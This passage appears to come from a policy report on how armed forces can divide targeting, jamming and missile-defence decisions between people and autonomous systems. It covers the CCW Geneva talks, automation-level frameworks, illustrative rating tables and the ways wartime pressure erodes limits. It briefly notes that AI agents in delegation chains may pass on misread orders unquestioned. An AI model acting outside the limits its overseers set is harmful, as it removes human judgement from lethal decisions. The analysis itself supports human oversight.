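The most specific limits come from the UN talks in Geneva. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by the group of governmental experts, called for a human to assess the legal obligations and for limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area, and the number of engagements that a weapon may undertake by itself. A planner can write a number or a list for each of these limits, which is impossible with a word like "appropriate".

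Drafters also removed and later restored other criteria. In January, Human Rights Watch complained that they had deleted a requirement for effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (*Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2026). According to the ICRC (2026), by August a draft included those four words again and prohibited weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires.

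AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed on a text on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down". Some governments also stated how they interpreted the text. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase.

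In November the states gave the experts until the end of 2028 to write an international instrument and will decide only then whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

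Any binding text will need to settle whether people can exercise control indirectly, before the system selects its target. The chair of the talks put this question to delegates in an earlier session, recorded in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If indirect control counts, a commander who sets good limits has met the requirement. If it doesn't, somebody must approve each attack, and automatic ship defences will need an exemption.

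### Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens

By the late 1990s, automation researchers had moved beyond simple comparisons of capability. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described three ways automation can go wrong. People can rely on it too much, they can neglect it when it would help, and designers can automate a function without considering how that changes the operator's work.

In 2000 Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a method for choosing what to automate and how far. The designer divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation on a ten-point scale. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer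 carries it out. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

The designer then picks a provisional level for each function and considers its effects on the operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. If these are acceptable, the designer asks how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors would do. If the answers are unacceptable, the designer picks another level and starts again. For air traffic control, the three researchers favoured a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information, but for high-risk decisions they would let the machine only suggest an action. They made an exception where nobody could react in time, as when a nuclear reactor lowers its control rods automatically.

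Dividing a task into functions helps armed forces, because "who should handle jamming?" is too broad a question. Software can find the enemy's frequency and calculate the power needed to jam it, while an officer decides whether to jam at all. The advice on risky decisions weakens as machines make fewer errors. Parasuraman and colleagues defined risk as the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it causes. Suppose an error causes 1,000 units of harm and the machine makes one in 10% of cases, for a risk of 100. If a new version makes one in 0.1% of cases, the risk falls to 1, and most of the reason to keep the machine at level 4 disappears. The effects on the operator don't shrink as the machine improves, and complacency may get worse.

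### Two civilian frameworks

Two frameworks from 2026 for delegating work to AI use criteria much like those for military tasks. Tomašev and colleagues list 11 characteristics of a task, including how critical it is, how uncertain the situation is, how easily someone can verify the result, and how subjective success is. When success is a matter of preference, they would have a person specify what is wanted and give repeated feedback. The person delegating doesn't need to trust whoever does the work if the result is easy to verify.

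Tomašev and colleagues also warn about long chains of delegation. Subordinates carry out some instructions without thinking about them, and AI models similarly comply with anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. If a planning agent slightly misreads an order and passes it to a targeting agent, which passes it to a drone, the error may go unquestioned. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous. A force would therefore need to rate the handovers as well as the tasks.

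After rating a task on 11 characteristics, a planner still needs a rule for turning the ratings into a decision. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, offers one for office teams. The planner rates how well defined the task is, how easy the output is to verify, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI has done on this type of task. A matrix then shows how much autonomy to give the AI. When a task is well defined and easy to verify and the AI has a mature record, the AI may work independently within set bounds if errors would do little harm, but a person must review every output if errors would be serious. When a task is poorly defined or hard to verify, the AI may at most assist a person, and the team doesn't use it at all if errors would be serious.

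The matrix is easy to apply, but it has gaps. Apart from its catch-all rows, it covers only five of the 12 combinations of the first, second and fourth ratings. It has no row, for example, for a mature AI on a well-defined task that is moderately hard to verify. People will fill such gaps by guessing. In Bara's own imaginary example, the team lets an AI with an emerging record draft user documentation for full review, although the nearest row would allow it only to assist. The documentation then needs significant revision, and the team moves it down a tier.

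The matrix would also fail for missile defence on a ship. The task is well defined but only partly verifiable in the moment, and an error is very serious. Even if the software had an established record, the matrix would only let it assist a person, who would have no time to act. Bara's ratings cover how good the AI is, but not how much time is available or how good its human replacement would be. Bara presents the thresholds as informed estimates, and nobody has yet tested the framework in the field.

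### Six tasks, rated

Forces can combine the criteria in three main ways: set minimum conditions that an action must meet, calculate a weighted score, or set limits within which a commander lets the machine act. To compare them, the table rates six military tasks from 0 (no concern) to 3 (serious concern). The ratings are illustrative, and a real staff would need evidence for each one.

| Task | Cannot be undone | Hard to check | Needs a fresh legal judgement | Value choice | Escalation | Harm from a repeated fault | Total out of 18 | Time to decide |
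|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship missile defence | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Seconds |
| Generating plans | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Hours |
| Jamming near a border | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | Minutes |
| Striking a person in a town | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 15 | Minutes |
| Boarding a third state's ship | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 12 | Hours |
| Assessing a nuclear launch warning | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 13 | Minutes |

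Jamming gets a 3 for escalation because the signal could blind a hostile neighbour's air-defence radar. The nuclear warning gets only a 1 for values because whether missiles are coming is a question of fact, although how to respond is not. Boarding gets a 0 for repeated faults because it is a single operation carried out by people.

### Minimum conditions

Suppose a machine may act without approval only if the action has no rating of 3. Machines could then generate plans without approval, but the other five tasks would go to people. Those five include missile defence, where the crew can't use the authority the rule gives them.

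The example shows what is wrong with a long list of conditions. If a task fails one, the machine's action is worrying, but a person wouldn't necessarily do better. Long lists can also block most tasks. If each of six independent conditions lets through 80% of tasks, only 26% pass all six.

A minimum condition is useful because no advantage elsewhere can outweigh it. Under the rule "Only the government may order action against a state outside the war", the decision to board belongs to the government, even if the software can identify the cargo with high confidence. Such conditions work best when they are few, when anyone can tell whether they apply, and when each names someone with the time and information to decide instead of the machine.

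The conditions in the Senate draft concern the system rather than the action. A drone can have a stop button, good records and a manual mode, and its commander can still send it into a crowded market, so a force needs conditions on both the system and the action.

### Weighted scores

To calculate a weighted score, the planner multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the products, and divides the sum by the highest possible total. For example, a force might require a person to decide whenever the score is at least 50%.

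With equal weights, jamming scores 8 out of 18, or 44%, so the machine decides. If the planner doubles the weight on escalation, jamming scores 11 out of 21, or 52%, and a person must decide. The other five allocations stay the same. The facts about the jammer are the same in both cases, and no test could show which weight is right.

A small disagreement about a rating has the same effect. If one officer thinks a repeated fault in the jammer deserves a 2 rather than a 1, the equally weighted score rises to exactly 50%. An officer who wants a particular answer can usually find a rating to change by a point.

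A task that poses a grave danger can also get a low score if it rates low on most criteria. Suppose a force wants to spend ten minutes dazzling a satellite that an enemy uses to watch for nuclear launches. The effect ends by itself, the target is easy to identify, and nobody is nearby. The planner gives the task a 1 for law, a 3 for escalation and 0 for everything else. The task scores 22%, less than jamming a radio, so the machine decides. Escalation would have to count more than four times as much as each other criterion for a person to decide instead.

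Missile defence scores 56%, so it goes to the crew, as it did under the minimum conditions. Much of that score comes from its irreversible effects, but irreversibility is a reason for accuracy and more care whether a person or a machine decides.

Scores are more useful for deciding how long to check each proposal. If analysts have 20 hours to review 100 proposals, they can give the ten with the highest scores an hour each and the rest about seven minutes. If a weight is slightly wrong, some proposals then get too much or too little checking, but no decision moves from a person to a machine.

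### Limits set by a commander

The third method is the limits rule from the irrigation pipes case. Under this rule, a colonel decides where, for how long and against what the software may act, and how many strikes it may make before a review. The Geneva draft calls for limits on the same four things. This table compares the three methods' results.

| Task | Minimum conditions | Equal-weight score | Limits a commander could set |
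|---|---|---|---|
| Ship missile defence | Person | Person | Fast objects closing on the ship, away from airline routes, while the crew has automatic mode on |
| Generating plans | Machine | Machine | Software may propose plans but issue no orders |
| Jamming near a border | Person | Machine | Listed frequencies, a maximum power and direction, 20 minutes at a time |
| Striking a person in a town | Person | Person | Only very narrow ones, such as one window for two minutes |
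| Boarding a third state's ship | Person | Person | None, because the government must decide each time |
| Assessing a nuclear launch warning | Person | Person | Software may raise an alarm, but a person must also confirm it |

For missile defence, only the limits give a workable answer. They also suit jamming, because a planner can calculate many of them. In open terrain, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so if a jammer is 5 km from its target and 20 km from the border, its signal is a sixteenth as strong at the border as at the target. A planner who knows how sensitive the neighbour's radar is can calculate a maximum power that won't interfere with it. The commander can fix that maximum in advance, and software can then choose when to jam.

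In a town, limits work only while the facts behind them hold. Suppose civilians walk into the line of fire at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that at least one arrives is 18% within two minutes and 95% within half an hour. A two-minute limit on one window is close to approving a single strike, so the limits rule and individual approval give nearly the same result.

A commander can also use the machine's error rate to set how many engagements it may make before the next review. Suppose the machine gets 2% of its targets wrong and the commander will accept at most a 10% chance of any mistake in that period. The machine may then make five engagements, which carry a 9.6% chance of at least one error. With an error rate of 0.1%, it could make 105. The same rule therefore gives a more accurate machine more freedom. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. A single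 fault could make all 105 engagements mistakes, so the commander should also cap the number of engagements at the number of mistakes the force could bear.

Forces that set limits must also decide who may set them. A lieutenant shouldn't be able to authorise jamming that could blind another state's radar, even for 20 minutes. The methods therefore work best together. A short list of conditions reserves a few actions for named authorities, limits apply to the repeated actions that remain, and scores determine how closely staff check the results. For jamming near a border, the government would approve the operation, the commander would set the power and the timer, and the software would choose when to jam. Analysts would spend more time on the logs from the jammers closest to the border.

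### Who rates the tasks, and on what evidence

Filling in a row of the rating table takes several people. Testers know how often the software is wrong and how long people take to notice a fault. Lawyers can judge whether an attack needs a fresh legal assessment, and political advisers know more than a targeting officer about how a neighbouring state might react. The commander is responsible for the value choices. Operators should rate the time available, since they know how long a check takes during a night shift.

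The people who rate a task shouldn't be the ones who want the action to go ahead. Two groups could also rate the task separately and compare their answers. If one gives jamming a 1 for escalation and the other a 3, they probably know different things, and learning what each group knows is more useful than averaging the two scores.

The staff should rate a task before the force buys the system, before each operation, and whenever something important changes during it. They can list such changes in advance: a software update, a new enemy decoy, a lost data link, the start of peace talks. Even if none of these events occurs, each rating should expire on a set date, as certifications should.

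Forces could directly adopt Bara's rule for evidence, which counts an AI's record only toward the type of task it comes from, whatever else the AI can do. Winning dogfights, for example, would not help a machine qualify for tasks in a town. Bara also makes demotion faster than promotion. An AI needs three good cycles of work to move up from the lowest tier, five for the next step and eight for the last. It loses its tier immediately after a critical error, and any member of the team can trigger the demotion without approval.

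The required numbers of cycles are too small for weapons. If each cycle were an exercise with one engagement, eight successes in a row would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. A force should count engagements instead of cycles and base the required number on the error rate it needs to rule out. An enemy could also exploit fast demotion. If any sailor could switch off a ship's automatic guns after one error, an enemy might use a decoy to provoke that error just before the real attack. The rule should specify what takes over after a demotion, such as a second automatic system or a narrower sector of fire.

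Most of this depends on testers having enough funding. The Arms Control Association noted that the Senate draft makes the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that systems work against adaptive enemies, while the year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which a staff could use to revise its ratings after accidents elsewhere.

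### How the pressure to win wears down the rule

A force can get around a rule without breaking it by changing what the rule applies to. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If software chooses the targets and a person presses the button for each one, officials may decide that the weapon isn't autonomous and needs no senior review. CSIS would treat the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Rating tasks instead of weapons avoids some of this disagreement, because targets must be chosen whatever the equipment is called.

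Forces can also get around a rule by using its exceptions. The US deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need, as the Congressional Research Service explains, but in a war nearly every need is urgent. A waiver is safer if it covers one system for a fixed period and if somebody outside the programme counts how many waivers are in force.

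Limits can also grow a little at a time. Suppose a commander extends both the colonel's six-hour limit and the permitted area by 20% each week. After five weeks the machine may operate for about 15 hours at a stretch in two and a half times the original area, although no single extension looked reckless. Anyone who approves an extension should therefore compare the new limits with the original ones and the reasons for them, not with last week's.

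There is plenty of pressure of this kind in 2026. Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a rushed revision of Directive 3000.09 could compress testing and curtail human judgement. The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring drones into service faster, and wants it operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, if Congress passes no legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" to set up the command. A fast schedule doesn't prove that testing will suffer, but officers whose success depends on meeting a deadline have a reason to read a rating generously.

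A force that wants to keep its limits in wartime can't count on a company to enforce them, because suppliers can come under pressure too. The Arms Control Association reported that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic after the company refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

Bara also notes that the better the AI performs, the harder it becomes to justify the effort of checking it. Planting errors to test reviewers is one of the first practices a hurried organisation drops. A force can protect this practice by making the permission depend on it, so that the software stops proposing strikes if nobody has planted an error in the past week.

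Rules can also become too strict under pressure, as when the Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing even in self-defence after the 2003 shootdowns. Crews will find a way around a rule they think will get them killed. It helps to write an emergency version of the rules in peacetime, with wider limits, the conditions for switching to it, and when it expires. A ship's emergency limits might let its guns fire for ten minutes at anything fast and low once two independent sensors have confirmed an attack.

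Commanders will also find it easier to defend a limit if they know how many strikes it rules out and what those targets go on to do. Suppose a ban on strikes within 500 metres of a house ruled out 12 of last month's 300 possible strikes, and three of those 12 targets later fired rockets. A commander can weigh those rocket attacks against the risk to people in the houses, and either keep the limit or change it openly. Without such figures, officers are likely to blame the limit for every rocket attack.
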